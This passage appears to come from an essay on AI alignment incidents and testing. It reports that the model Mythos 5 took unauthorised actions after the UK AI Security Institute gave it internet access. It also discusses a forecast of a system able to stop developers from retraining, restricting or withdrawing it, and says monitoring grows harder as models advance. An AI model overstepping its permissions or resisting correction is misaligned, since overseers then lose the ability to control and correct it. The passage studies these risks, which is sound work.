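Anthropic's audits before release did not detect misalignment as severe as the incidents later revealed, because the company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has now added such tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. Anthropic also drew on that case for the new tests.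 But once developers use a test to decide which training changes to keep, its score becomes subject to Goodhart's law.

Pope expected existing alignment methods to keep working as models became more capable, given ordinary engineering work. Mythos 5.1 fits that expectation, since it was more capable than Mythos 5 but behaved better after its developer changed the training. But Anthropic warns that monitoring models and removing flawed rewards become harder as models advance. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers.

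The developers made all these corrections while they could still retrain, restrict or withdraw their models. Soares's forecast concerns a system capable enough to stop them from doing so, and such a system would keep any faults that no test had found.
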